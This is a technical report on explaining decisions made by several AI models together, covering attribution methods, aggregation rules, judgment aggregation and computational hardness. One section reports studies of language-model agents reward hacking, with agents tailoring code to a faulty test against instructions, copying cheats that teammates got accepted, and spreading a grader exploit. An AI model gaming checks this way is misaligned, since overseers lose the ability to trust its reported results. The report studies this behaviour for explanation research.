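# Explaining decisions made by several AI models together

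## Decisions made by several models, and what it means to explain them

Many decisions that appear to come from one AI model come from several models whose outputs a program combines. In a compound system, the output depends on two or more models, or on several calls to one model, joined by fixed or learned rules. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues introduced the term in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024) and argued that such systems increasingly produce the best results in AI. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) uses the term to cover multi-agent systems, language-model pipelines and language-model programs.

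Researchers have built many methods for explaining what a single model did. Anyone explaining a compound system's decision usually starts from those methods and must check whether their results still hold once the program has combined the models.

### Four examples

The simplest way for several models to decide together is to vote. *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis, 2026) studies groups of classifiers that each vote for one label. The label with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. If three classifiers out of five label a picture "cat" and two label it "dog", the system's answer is "cat".

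Several monitors often feed a single alarm. *VSCOUT* (Martinez, 2026) describes a system that checks records of an industrial process for abnormal readings. It computes four yes-or-no indicators for each reading: whether the reading comes after a lasting shift in the data, whether a group of outlier detectors flags it, whether it lies far from the normal average, and whether a neural network trained on normal data reconstructs it badly. The system labels the reading abnormal when at least two of the four are yes. The outlier-detector indicator is itself a small compound system, because it combines the detectors' results by a vote or a similar rule.

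Credit decisions often depend on a score from another firm. *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman, OQ, whom a lender had turned down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit information agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. The Court of Justice noted that a lender in this position generally does not have that information either. SCHUFA also said that its clients made the actual decisions, but the German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. The Court of Justice held that producing the score already counts as an automated decision when the lender draws strongly on it.

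The last example is a language-model agent, a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out a task with tools. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which a planner splits the task into parts and stores interim results in a shared memory, an executor calls an outside data service, and the system then assembles an answer. An error at one step can affect later steps. In the paper's illustration, a mistake in perception narrows the reasoning two steps later, influences the choice of tool four steps after the mistake, and causes a visible failure only seven steps after it.

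### Parts, rules and wholes

A component is one model, agent or module inside a compound system. The aggregation rule turns the components' outputs into one decision. In the examples, the rules are a count of votes, a threshold of two indicators out of four, the lender's own decision procedure, and the program that runs the agent. Some rules also decide which components run. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) use a cascade to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A classifier that needs little compute scores every request. The system passes requests that score below a lower threshold and flags those that score above an upper one. A language model that needs more compute decides the rest.

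The rule for combining components can matter as much as the components. If five detectors each raise a false alarm on 5% of normal readings, independently of one another, the formulas Martinez gives for combining detectors imply that a majority rule raises a false alarm on about 0.12% of normal readings. A rule that requires all five to flag a reading raises one on about three in ten million, and a rule that accepts any single flag raises one on about 23%. Independence is a generous assumption. Martinez warns that two of the four indicators in *VSCOUT* tend to fire together, because the network often does a poor job of reconstructing readings far from the average, so agreement between those two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

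*ReAP* (2026) reports results for two robot failure monitors. One detects visible failures, and the other predicts trouble from the robot's next action. In 150 test runs of one robot policy, both monitors raised an alarm at some point in 47 runs, 41 of which were real failures. An AND rule flags only those 47 runs, while an OR rule also flags every run in which only one monitor raised an alarm. Which runs are flagged therefore depends on the rule, even when the monitor outputs are the same.

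A per-component explanation covers why one component gave its output. A system-level explanation covers why the compound system gave its decision. Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, argue that the first kind does not add up to the second without further explanation: "Composition itself requires explanation." In their example, one part of a model computes a risk factor from age and another computes one from blood pressure. A reader can understand both parts and still not know whether the model adds the factors or multiplies them. If the age factor is 2 and the blood pressure factor is 3, halving the age factor lowers an added risk from 5 to 4 and a multiplied risk from 6 to 3. Merry and colleagues therefore ask for both structural coverage (an explanation for every part) and compositional coverage (an explanation for every connection between parts). They wrote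 about parts inside one model, but the argument applies at least as strongly when the parts are separate models with separate owners.

Lenders face this problem even with a single model. In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022) note that a declined applicant is entitled to an explanation. Identifying the factors responsible is straightforward when the model adds up separate effects, but not when factors interact.

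### Inputs, components and steps

People who ask why a system decided something may be asking any of three questions, and an answer to one is often mistaken for an answer to another.

- Which inputs mattered? This concerns the data that entered the system, such as an unpaid bill or a sentence in a prompt.
- Which components mattered? This concerns the models, such as the agency's score as against the bank's own model.
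- Which step mattered? This concerns a point in a run. A planner may act ten times in one task, and naming the planner leaves open which of its ten actions did the damage.

Suppose a research agent reports the wrong revenue for a company. The error may come from an input (a web page with an outdated table), a component (a summarising model that dropped the date) and a step (the planner skipping a check). All three explanations can be true at once, and they call for different repairs. Benchmarks for agents mostly test whether the faulty step can be identified, meaning the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

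*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that researchers use the same techniques, such as removing something and measuring the change, to answer different questions about input features, training data and components. The paper uses "component" for a piece inside one model, such as a neuron or a layer, while this report uses it for a whole model, agent or module.

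A separate choice is whether to explain one decision or average performance. Sarpe and colleagues define one calculation for a single data point and another that averages it over a test set. A classifier with the largest average share of an ensemble's accuracy can still vote for the wrong label on a particular picture, where its share is zero or negative. The average helps an engineer decide which models to keep, but a person whose application was rejected needs the calculation for that application.

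### Value functions and baselines

An attribution is a set of numbers that divides an outcome among players, which can be inputs, components or steps. To compute one, an analyst first has to define a value function v. If N is the set of all n players, v gives each subset S of N a number v(S), the outcome when only the players in S take part.

For a two-label vote, Sarpe and colleagues set v(S) to 1 if most classifiers in S choose the correct label, 1/2 if they tie, and 0 otherwise. This measures correctness, so it requires the true label. To explain why the system output "cat", whether or not that label is correct, one should instead base v(S) on whether S would also output "cat".

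*Explaining by Removing* (2020) breaks many explanation methods into three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the effect. The choice of behaviour can hide or reveal a fault. In Chen, Lundberg and Lee's 2021 preprint, *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*, the researchers deliberately switched body weight from kilograms to pounds in part of the test data for a model that predicts death. Attributions of the model's prediction had much the same shape as in training, so the fault was hard to spot. When the researchers attributed the model's error instead, the false weights stood out among people who had died, but the fault remained unclear among those who had survived.

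Removal also needs a baseline, the reference input or replacement component against which the analyst measures a contribution. The journal version, *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022), shows how much an explanation depends on this choice. It explains the predicted 15-year mortality risk of a 74-year-old man. When he was compared with the general population, his age and sex dominated the explanation. When he was compared with other older men, sex no longer contributed, age contributed less, and physical activity contributed much more. Both explanations are valid, but they answer different questions, so an explanation is incomplete unless it states its baseline.

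The analyst must likewise choose what it means for a component to be "absent." A voting model can be left out of the vote, but removing a planner stops the whole agent, so the analyst may prefer to substitute a weaker planner.

### Shapley and Banzhaf values

Given a value function, the marginal contribution of player i to a subset S that does not contain it is v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value is a player's average marginal contribution over all orders in which the players could join:

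$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S join before i. The Banzhaf value is the plain average over all subsets of the other players:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{\,n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$$

Shapley values always add up to v(N), the whole outcome, if the empty set has value 0, but Banzhaf values may not. Sarpe and colleagues recommend Shapley values when the shares must add up, and describe Banzhaf values as more robust to noise and easier to estimate. Both formulas sum over subsets of players, and the number of subsets doubles with each added player, although the structure of votes allows a shortcut.

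If a system needs both components A and B to succeed, v is 1 for the pair and 0 for A alone, B alone or neither. Whichever component joins first adds 0 and the other adds 1, so each averages 1/2 over the two possible orders. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 1, the value of full success. Each component's Banzhaf value is also 1/2, because A adds 0 to the empty set and 1 to the set containing B, and the same holds for B with the roles swapped. If the system needs three components, the two measures differ. Each component then has a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values add up to only 3/4.

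If either component is instead enough on its own, the first to join adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again gets 1/2.

| | Both needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Success of A alone | 0 | 1 |
| Loss when only A is removed | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value of A | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The first two rows are common shortcuts, a component's solo performance and its leave-one-out effect. Sarpe and colleagues object that each is based on only one of the many possible groups and so misses how components interact. The table supports this objection, but it also shows a drawback of averaging over all groups, as the Shapley and Banzhaf values do. These values are the same for a system that fails when A fails and for one with a spare.

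Zhu and colleagues go further and doubt that Shapley values suit agents at all. An agent without perception cannot plan, and one without tools cannot act, so most subsets of its components have no defined result or fail trivially. Giving every failing subset the value 0 makes the formula computable, but it then assigns five essential components one fifth of the credit each, regardless of which did the hard part. This is a good objection to deleting components. It is much weaker when the baseline replaces each component with a less capable one that still works, because every mixture of original and replacement parts can then run and produce a result.

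### Counterfactual tests and the main question

A counterfactual test changes one thing, holds the rest fixed, and checks whether the decision changes. A component is pivotal if changing its output alone would change the decision. In a 3–2 vote, each of the three winning voters is pivotal because switching would reverse the result, but in a 4–1 vote no voter is pivotal. Similarly, if an alarm needs two of four indicators to fire, cancelling one stops the alarm when exactly two have fired, but not when three have.

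*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (2026) deals with failures of systems built from opaque components. It distinguishes sufficient explanations, which give conditions that are enough to produce the outcome, from necessary explanations, which give conditions without which it would not have happened. In a 4–1 vote, any three of the four winning votes are sufficient and no single vote is necessary, yet it would be odd to say that none of them contributed to the result. To find necessary explanations, the paper uses degree of responsibility, which equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the number of other things that would have to change before a given factor became pivotal. Each winning voter therefore scores 1 in a 3–2 vote, 1/2 in a 4–1 vote and 1/3 in a unanimous vote of five.

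With these tools the main question of the subject has a precise form: can correct explanations of every part still mislead about the whole?

An invented case suggests that explanations that are each correct can mislead when combined. Suppose a credit agency takes 20 points off an applicant's score for a recent change of address. The bank's own model starts from that score and adds 20 points for the same move, because a move often follows a new job. The agency correctly tells the applicant that the move lowered the score, and the bank correctly reports that it relied on the score. An applicant who combines the two explanations will conclude that the move counted against them. However, a counterfactual test on the whole system shows that the move had no effect.

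In that case an analyst with access to both models could find the error by tracing the input through them. In other cases, the individual models do not contain enough information to determine the combined result. *Reconciling Explanations in Multi-Model Systems through Probabilistic Argumentation* (Hong and Fan, 2024) describes a diagnostic system in which one model uses a brain scan to estimate a 0.7 probability of a brain abnormality, and another uses a cognitive test to estimate a 0.6 probability of a cognitive abnormality. A diagnosis model puts the chance of early Alzheimer's disease at 0.6 given the brain abnormality and at 0.5 given the cognitive one. The probability that the patient has both Alzheimer's and a brain abnormality is therefore 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and the probability of both Alzheimer's and a cognitive abnormality is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If the disease never occurs without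 a brain abnormality, its total probability is 0.42. If it is present in every case without a cognitive abnormality, which has probability 0.4, the total is 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.70. Both totals are consistent with the individual models' outputs. The paper offers an optimistic rule that picks the highest value, a pessimistic rule that picks the lowest, and a neutral rule that assumes as little as possible about the missing information. Each rule is a decision about how to combine the models that does not appear in any individual model's explanation.

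## Testing whether explanations of the parts describe the whole

Someone who already has explanations of the single models can find out whether they describe the combined decision by answering three questions in order.

1. What is the aggregation rule? The analyst writes it down as a formula or a few lines of code, with every weight, threshold and tie-break.
2. Is the rule linear in the components' outputs? It is if the system's output is a weighted sum of the components' outputs and the weights stay the same from case to case.
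3. Do the components behave in the system as they do alone?

If the answers to questions 2 and 3 are both yes, the components' attributions add up to the correct attribution for the system. If either answer is no, the sum may still happen to be right, but the analyst has to check it against the system itself.

The invented credit case, in which an agency takes off 20 points for a change of address and the bank adds 20 back, passes this test. The bank's rule is a sum, so attributions of −20 and +20 correctly add up to 0. The applicant reached the wrong conclusion because the two firms gave their reasons without the numbers.

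### Averaged scores

Averages behave well because Shapley values are linear. *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) writes out this property for two value functions, here called v and u, and a constant a:

$$\phi_i(v + u) = \phi_i(v) + \phi_i(u), \qquad \phi_i(a v) = a\,\phi_i(v)$$

Suppose a system's score is a weighted average of m models' scores, with weights w₁ to wₘ. If the analyst removes inputs in the same way for every model, the system's value function V is the same weighted average of the models' value functions. Linearity then gives

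$$\phi_i(V) = \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\,\phi_i(v_k)$$

The system's attribution is therefore exactly the weighted average of the models' attributions. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) uses the same property to prove that a weighted average of Shapley explanations for neighbouring data points is itself a set of Shapley values. Banzhaf values are linear too, as Sarpe and colleagues note, so they can also be averaged.

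The models can be arbitrarily complicated. Suppose model A scores 10 if inputs 1 and 2 are both present and 0 otherwise, while model B scores 4 if input 1 is present and 0 otherwise. With both inputs present and a baseline of 0, the Shapley values for inputs 1 and 2 are 5 and 5 in model A, and 4 and 0 in model B. Averaging across the models gives 4.5 for input 1 and 2.5 for input 2, which add up to 7, the average of the two models' scores. Calculating Shapley values directly from the averaged score gives the same two numbers.

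The result depends on details that separate firms may not share, such as the baseline. Suppose an agency and a bank each use a model that adds one point per thousand euros of income, and an applicant earns 40,000 euros. The agency compares the applicant with people who earn 30,000 and reports +10, while the bank compares the applicant with people who earn 50,000 and reports −10. The average of these attributions is 0, but the correct attribution for the averaged score is +10 against the lower income and −10 against the higher one.

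Rescaling each model's attributions before combining them also gives the wrong result. If model A reports 50% and 50% and model B reports 100% and 0%, the average is 75% and 25%. The true shares of the combined score are 64% and 36%, because A contributed more points than B. Finally, averaging attributions requires fixed weights. A router's weights change with the input because it uses the input to choose a model, so averaging the models' attributions leaves out the input's effect on that choice.

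### Votes and thresholds

A majority vote is not linear. Suppose three models each read a different input and vote yes if that input is 1. The inputs are (1, 1, 0) and the baseline for each is 0. Models 1 and 2 each have an attribution of 1 for their own input. Model 3 votes no, as it would at the baseline, so all its attributions are 0. Averaging the three models' attributions gives 1/3, 1/3 and 0. These add up to 2/3, the share of models that voted yes, and they explain that share exactly.

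The majority decision, however, went from 0 to 1. Its value function is 1 for any subset that contains both input 1 and input 2, and 0 for every other subset. Each of these inputs has a Shapley value of 1/2, as with two components that are both needed.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the models' attributions | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Attribution of the majority decision | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

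In this example, multiplying the first row by 3/2 gives the second, so the error may look harmless. It can be much worse. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, give an example with three yes-or-no inputs, all equal to 1, and the score

$$\hat{Y} = A_1 + A_2 + 10A_1A_3 + 10A_2A_3$$

The system acts if the score is at least 1. The score is 22, and the Shapley values of A₁, A₂ and A₃ for the score are 6, 6 and 10. A₃ has the largest value but no effect on the decision, because it adds nothing on its own and the score already reaches the threshold once A₁ or A₂ is present. The Shapley values for the decision are 1/2, 1/2 and 0.

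One can read this formula as the sum of two models, one that scores A₁ + A₂ and one that scores the rest. Their attributions, (1, 1, 0) and (5, 5, 10), correctly add up to (6, 6, 10), but the threshold then changes how the inputs rank. Rescaling the sum can't correct the ranking, because it would have to turn the largest number, 10, into 0.

Multiplying the models' outputs also makes it harder to explain the whole from its parts. The same paper describes a promotion system in which one model estimates the probability that a customer will buy, another estimates how much the customer would spend, and the system multiplies the two. Suppose the probability rises from a baseline of 0.1 to 0.3, and the predicted spending rises from 50 dollars to 100. The increase in probability adds 10 dollars to the result at the baseline spending, but 20 dollars at the predicted spending. An explanation of the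 probability model alone therefore cannot show how many dollars the increase of 0.2 adds.

A lender that averages several models' scores and applies a cut-off can still publish the averaged attributions if it presents them as an explanation of the score. To explain the refusal, it has to apply the cut-off inside the value function. Even then, the weights don't show an applicant which changes would alter the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues therefore recommend counterfactual explanations, which they define as sets of inputs that alter the decision when changed together, with no smaller part of the set being enough. In their example, the only such set is A₁ and A₂ together. In the three-model vote above, changing either input 1 or input 2 is enough. Both decisions have Shapley values of 1/2, 1/2 and 0, but a person would have to change two inputs in the first case and only one in the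 second.

These calculations divide credit among inputs. Dividing credit among the voting models needs a different value function, with the models as the players.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Some systems collect reasons as well as verdicts from several models. Suppose an insurer has three models assess a claim. The insurer pays only if the policy covers this kind of damage (p) and the damage happened while the policy was in force (q).

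| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | no | no |
| Model 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model's answers are consistent, and an analyst could explain them correctly. But a majority accepts condition p, a majority accepts condition q, and a majority rejects the claim. A claimant who asks which condition failed cannot get a true answer about the system as a whole, because a majority accepts each condition.

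List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts, where most judges may find that a contract was valid and most may find that the defendant breached it, yet most may also find that the defendant is not liable. In another of their examples, three workers consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device, which they should do only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different point, so a majority accepts every point, but all three vote against the purchase.

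A different voting rule will not remove the problem. List and Pettit assume that each member's judgments are complete (the member accepts either a proposition or its negation), consistent (never both) and deductively closed (the member accepts whatever follows from the rest). They then place three conditions on the aggregation rule:

- Universal domain: the rule works for every possible combination of such judgments.
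- Anonymity: the result stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgments.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

They proved that no rule meeting all three conditions always produces group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. The result holds for any group of two or more members that judges at least the propositions p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q".

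The insurance table is enough to prove the case of three models. Two models accept p, two accept q, and two accept the negation of "p and q". Anonymity and systematicity require the rule to treat propositions with equal support alike, so it must accept all three or reject all three. Accepting all three is inconsistent. If the rule rejects all three, it rejects the negation of "p and q", so completeness requires it to accept "p and q". But p follows from "p and q", so the rule must also accept p, which it has rejected.

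The theorem depends on logical links between the propositions, so it doesn't apply to a system that votes on a single yes-or-no label. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) identifies which sets of propositions a group can decide separately while still meeting various conditions of this kind.

System designers can avoid this inconsistency in several ways, and each changes the correct explanation. A premise-based procedure takes votes only on p and q and derives the conclusion from them. The insurer then pays for the coherent reason that both conditions hold. This gives up systematicity, because the models' votes on the claim itself no longer count. The system can therefore reach a conclusion that most of its models reject, or even all of them, as in the workers' case. The result also depends on which propositions the designer treats as premises, and List and Pettit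 point out that people often disagree about this.

In a conclusion-based procedure, the models vote only on the claim, and the majority refuses it. This follows the models' verdicts but leaves the system without a shared reason. An accurate explanation would list both reasons: one model refused because the damage fell outside the policy period, and another because the policy did not cover it. If the insurer presented either as the system's reason, it would be giving a reason that two of the three models reject.

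Designers can also require more than a bare majority. If the models vote on k propositions, counting each proposition and its negation as one, a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistent results. For p, q and "p and q", the threshold is above two-thirds, so three models must agree unanimously. In the insurance case, the system would make no judgment at all. Or they can give up anonymity and let one model decide. An explanation of that model then explains the decision, and the other models matter only as far as they influence that model.

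Universal domain is the remaining condition. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the problem disappears if an odd number of members can be arranged in a line so that, for every proposition, all those that accept it are on one side of those that reject it. The member in the middle then agrees with the majority on everything, so its reasoning gives a coherent explanation of the whole system. Models that differ only in how strict they are would meet this condition. The three insurance models do not, because model 1 would have to be in the middle to fit the judgments on p and on q, but at one end to fit the judgments on "p and q".

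List and Pettit suggest that discussion might bring members' views close enough together to remove contradictions. *The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examined 1,980 discussions among five language-model agents on topics from citizens' assemblies. Discussion moved the agents' views further apart, whereas in human groups it brings views closer. The topics were contested questions of public policy, so the finding may not carry over to insurance claims. A designer who relies on discussion to remove contradictions would still have to check that it does.

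### Components that change in company

An explanation based on testing a component alone can fail in the full system, even if the system combines its components' outputs linearly, because other components may change how that component behaves. The clearest case is agents that read one another's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied agents that cheat to pass an automated check. Its 17 experiments used 20,111 agents, about four-fifths of them running on one model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor code to the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated.

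In teams, agents could open a shared file showing the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also controlled what each agent saw by planting records, which gives firmer evidence of cause. Showing agents one accepted cheat instead of none raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for gpt-5.6-luna and from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1.

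Vaid then varied the label on the same cheat. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record also carried a note that auditors had overturned the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. Both the label and the sight of working code affected copying. The scaffold's instructions had a separate effect. When lone agents saw only a sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not see that sentence.

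The largest experiment used 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This comparison is weaker evidence of cause than the planted records, because after the first round the experimenter did not decide which agents had cheating neighbours. The spread also depended on the task and the model. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. When shown an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often cheating starts in ordinary use.

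The models' weights were fixed in these experiments, so nothing inside the agents changed. An agent's output depends on both the task and the shared record, and the record is empty when the agent is tested alone. An explanation that covers only the task and the instructions therefore omits the input that changed the output. The analyst can correct this by treating messages from other components as inputs and choosing a baseline for them. Comparing the real record with an empty one measures the effect of the whole record. To measure the effect of acceptance, the analyst can instead compare the real record with the same record labeled "rejected".

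The same thing has happened without a planted cheat. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes a DeepMind case study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. After the group had correctly solved 37, one agent found a way to exploit a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library and then through messages, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but then adopted the exploit, so an explanation based on their early behaviour would have been wrong half an hour later.

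A preference measured in a lone agent is also likely to be a poorer guide to its behaviour in a large group. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) had language models play a simple coordination game and found that interaction could strengthen a model's bias, create a new one or override the model's own preference. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how likely an agent was to adopt an opinion, given how many others held it, in groups of 20 to 500. In larger groups, the majority's influence stayed the same or grew, while the influence of the agents' own bias tended to weaken.

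Discussion with other models can also improve a component model's judgments. In *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026), three small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google discussed their answers before giving them. This improved the group's judgments by more than aggregation alone could, on tasks that included estimation, forecasting and spotting hidden malicious behaviour. The individual models' judgments improved as well. The effect appeared only when the models came from different families.

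Zhu and colleagues conclude that explanations of single components assume one can understand a system by analysing its parts, and that this assumption fails for agent systems. Their conclusion holds for parts tested alone. However, an explanation of what an agent did with the messages it actually received can still be correct for that step, even if it does not explain where the messages came from.

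Components that never exchange messages can also be hard to separate. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) discusses a system that captions pictures with three models: one detects objects, one writes 500 possible sentences from the detected words, and one picks the best match. For one picture it produced "A blender sitting on top of a cake", although there was no blender. The detector had reported a blender with low confidence, and the final model chose the sentence even though the writer had ranked it 108th. Learned models lack the kind of specification that settles which part of a tax program went wrong, so one can explain all three outputs and still not know which model was at fault. Repairing one of them can even make the caption worse.

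To answer the third question in the test, the analyst should run each component on the same task with and without the other components' real outputs. If a component behaves differently in the two runs, only the explanation made with those outputs applies to the system.

### One explanation for several models

When separate explanations do not add up, researchers have tried to build a joint one. Artelt, Vrachimis and colleagues (2022), in *One Explanation to Rule them All*, look for a single explanation that is correct for every model and as simple as possible. They allow exceptions at a price:

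$$\min_{\gamma}\ \theta(\gamma) + \lambda \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \Psi(\gamma, h_i, x) \ge -\xi_i,\ \ \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here γ is the explanation, θ measures its complexity, and Ψ is at least 0 when γ correctly explains model hᵢ on input x. Each ξᵢ measures how badly the explanation fails for one model, and λ sets the penalty for these failures.

The researchers tested the idea on a simulated water network with 29 pressure sensors and 2 flow sensors. For each pressure sensor, a model predicted the reading from the other sensors, and the system raised an alarm if any prediction was too far from the measured value. Each of the 434 simulations had one faulty sensor. The joint explanation was one small change to the readings that would have prevented every model from triggering the alarm, and the sensor that needed the largest change was identified as faulty. This was correct in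 97% of cases. When the researchers instead explained each model separately and took the sensor that the most explanations pointed to, they found the faulty sensor in 0% of cases.

The joint method suits this system because its constraint matches the aggregation rule. The alarm sounds if any model triggers it, so a change stops the alarm only if none of the models still triggers it. The task was also easier than many real ones because the models were linear and each simulation had exactly one fault.

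In *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity*, Jiang, Rago and colleagues (2025) study what to tell a person whom several models have turned down by majority vote. They trained 150 small neural networks on each of three datasets, covering loans, reoffending and credit risk, and drew groups of 10, 20 or 30. Each network supplied one counterfactual, a changed version of the person's data that would reverse that network's prediction. When the researchers pooled the counterfactuals from the networks in the majority, almost every pool contained at least one that failed to reverse the prediction of another network in the majority. When they kept only the counterfactuals that reversed the predictions of all the networks in the majority, none remained for up to 70% of inputs.

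These figures overstate the problem for someone who only wants the decision reversed, because reversing a majority vote doesn't require winning every vote. In the paper's example, three models reject a loan and two accept it. Each rejecting model's counterfactual fails on one of the other two rejecting models, so none meets the researchers' standard. But each counterfactual changes two votes, so if the two accepting models don't switch, the loan is approved by four votes to one.

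Jiang and colleagues propose choosing the decision and the counterfactuals together. Their method treats models and counterfactuals as arguments that attack or support one another, and selects the largest compatible set. A model attacks any model that disagrees with it and any counterfactual that fails to change its prediction. In the experiments, the method always found counterfactuals that worked for every selected model, but it can overturn the majority. In the loan example, when the researchers also ranked the models by accuracy and simplicity, it selected the two accepting models and granted the loan. With 30 models and no such ranking, accuracy fell from 0.709 to 0.682 on the credit data and hardly changed on the other two datasets. The method is therefore a new aggregation rule and cannot explain a decision that a system has already made by majority vote.

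Hong and Fan treat the problem as one of missing information. In their diagnostic example, the probability of Alzheimer's disease could be anywhere between 0.42 and 0.70. They explain the whole with a joint probability distribution that agrees with every model's output. Computing this distribution becomes exponentially harder as models are added, so they assume that two findings are independent if neither feeds into the other, and they ignore findings that do not lead to the result in question.

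This assumption is doubtful in their own example, since a patient with a brain abnormality is presumably more likely to have a cognitive one. Even if the two abnormalities are independent, the models' outputs are consistent with any probability of the diagnosis from 0.42 to 0.70. The optimistic, pessimistic and neutral rules each give a value in that range, but only data on patients with both abnormalities, or with neither, could show which value is right.

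### When explanations agree

Explanations from several models can agree and still be wrong. In the water network, the separate explanations almost always agreed on one sensor, but it was the wrong one. Artelt and colleagues found that each explanation relied on some property of its model that let a very small change, unrelated to the fault, stop the model from reporting a fault. The explanations agreed because the models were similar.

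Agreement between explanations of different models can give some evidence of the models' quality, but it doesn't show how the system combines them. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) cites work on image classifiers in which models whose explanations were closer to the consensus tended to perform better. In the invented credit case, the agency's and the bank's explanations both list the change of address as a factor that mattered, but it had no effect on the final score.

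Disagreement between explanations is just as hard to interpret. Three models that each use a different input will have completely different attributions, all of them correct. The same paper notes that explanation methods disagree even when applied to one fixed model, so a conflict between two firms' explanations may come from their explanation methods.

Checks on an explanation can also conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that such checks share the aim of finding out whether an explanation's claim about a model is correct by testing it against comparison points. They can give different results because they use different points. For a compound system, the claim has to be about the combined output and the comparison has to run through the whole system, as the counterfactual test does in the credit case.

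## How hard it is to compute an exact explanation of combined models

When explanations of the individual models can't be combined to explain the joint decision, the analyst has to analyze the whole system, which can take far more computation than explaining each model. A system with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ possible inputs. At a million tests per second, trying them all takes about one second for 20 inputs and more than 36,000 years for 60.

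A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is hard if computer scientists expect no such algorithm to exist. Hardness concerns the worst case, so a particular system may be easy even though no method is fast on every system.

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) worked out how hard it is to explain equally or unequally weighted votes among three kinds of model: decision trees, linear models and neural networks. A decision tree applies a series of tests to the input and ends at a "leaf" that holds its output. A linear model adds up weighted inputs and outputs yes if the total reaches a threshold.

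### What counts as an explanation

In the earlier voting example, three models each read one input and vote yes if it is 1. The inputs are (1, 1, 0), so the system answers yes.

- A sufficient reason is a set of inputs that guarantees the decision whatever the other inputs are. Inputs 1 and 2 together are one. Input 1 alone is not, because the answer becomes no if input 2 changes to 0.
- The minimum change is the smallest counterfactual explanation, meaning the fewest inputs whose alteration can reverse the decision. Here one input is enough.
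- The count of completions is the share of all settings of the other inputs that keep the decision. With input 1 fixed at 1, three of the four settings do, so the count is 3/4.
- For the Shapley attribution, Bassan and colleagues let absent inputs vary at random, independently of one another, instead of setting them to 0. If each is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the values change from 1/2, 1/2 and 0 to 1/3, 1/3 and −1/6. The new values add up to 1/2, the difference between the actual decision (1) and the average decision (1/2).

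### From one model to a vote

For most of these explanations, moving from one simple model to a vote turns a tractable problem into a hard one.

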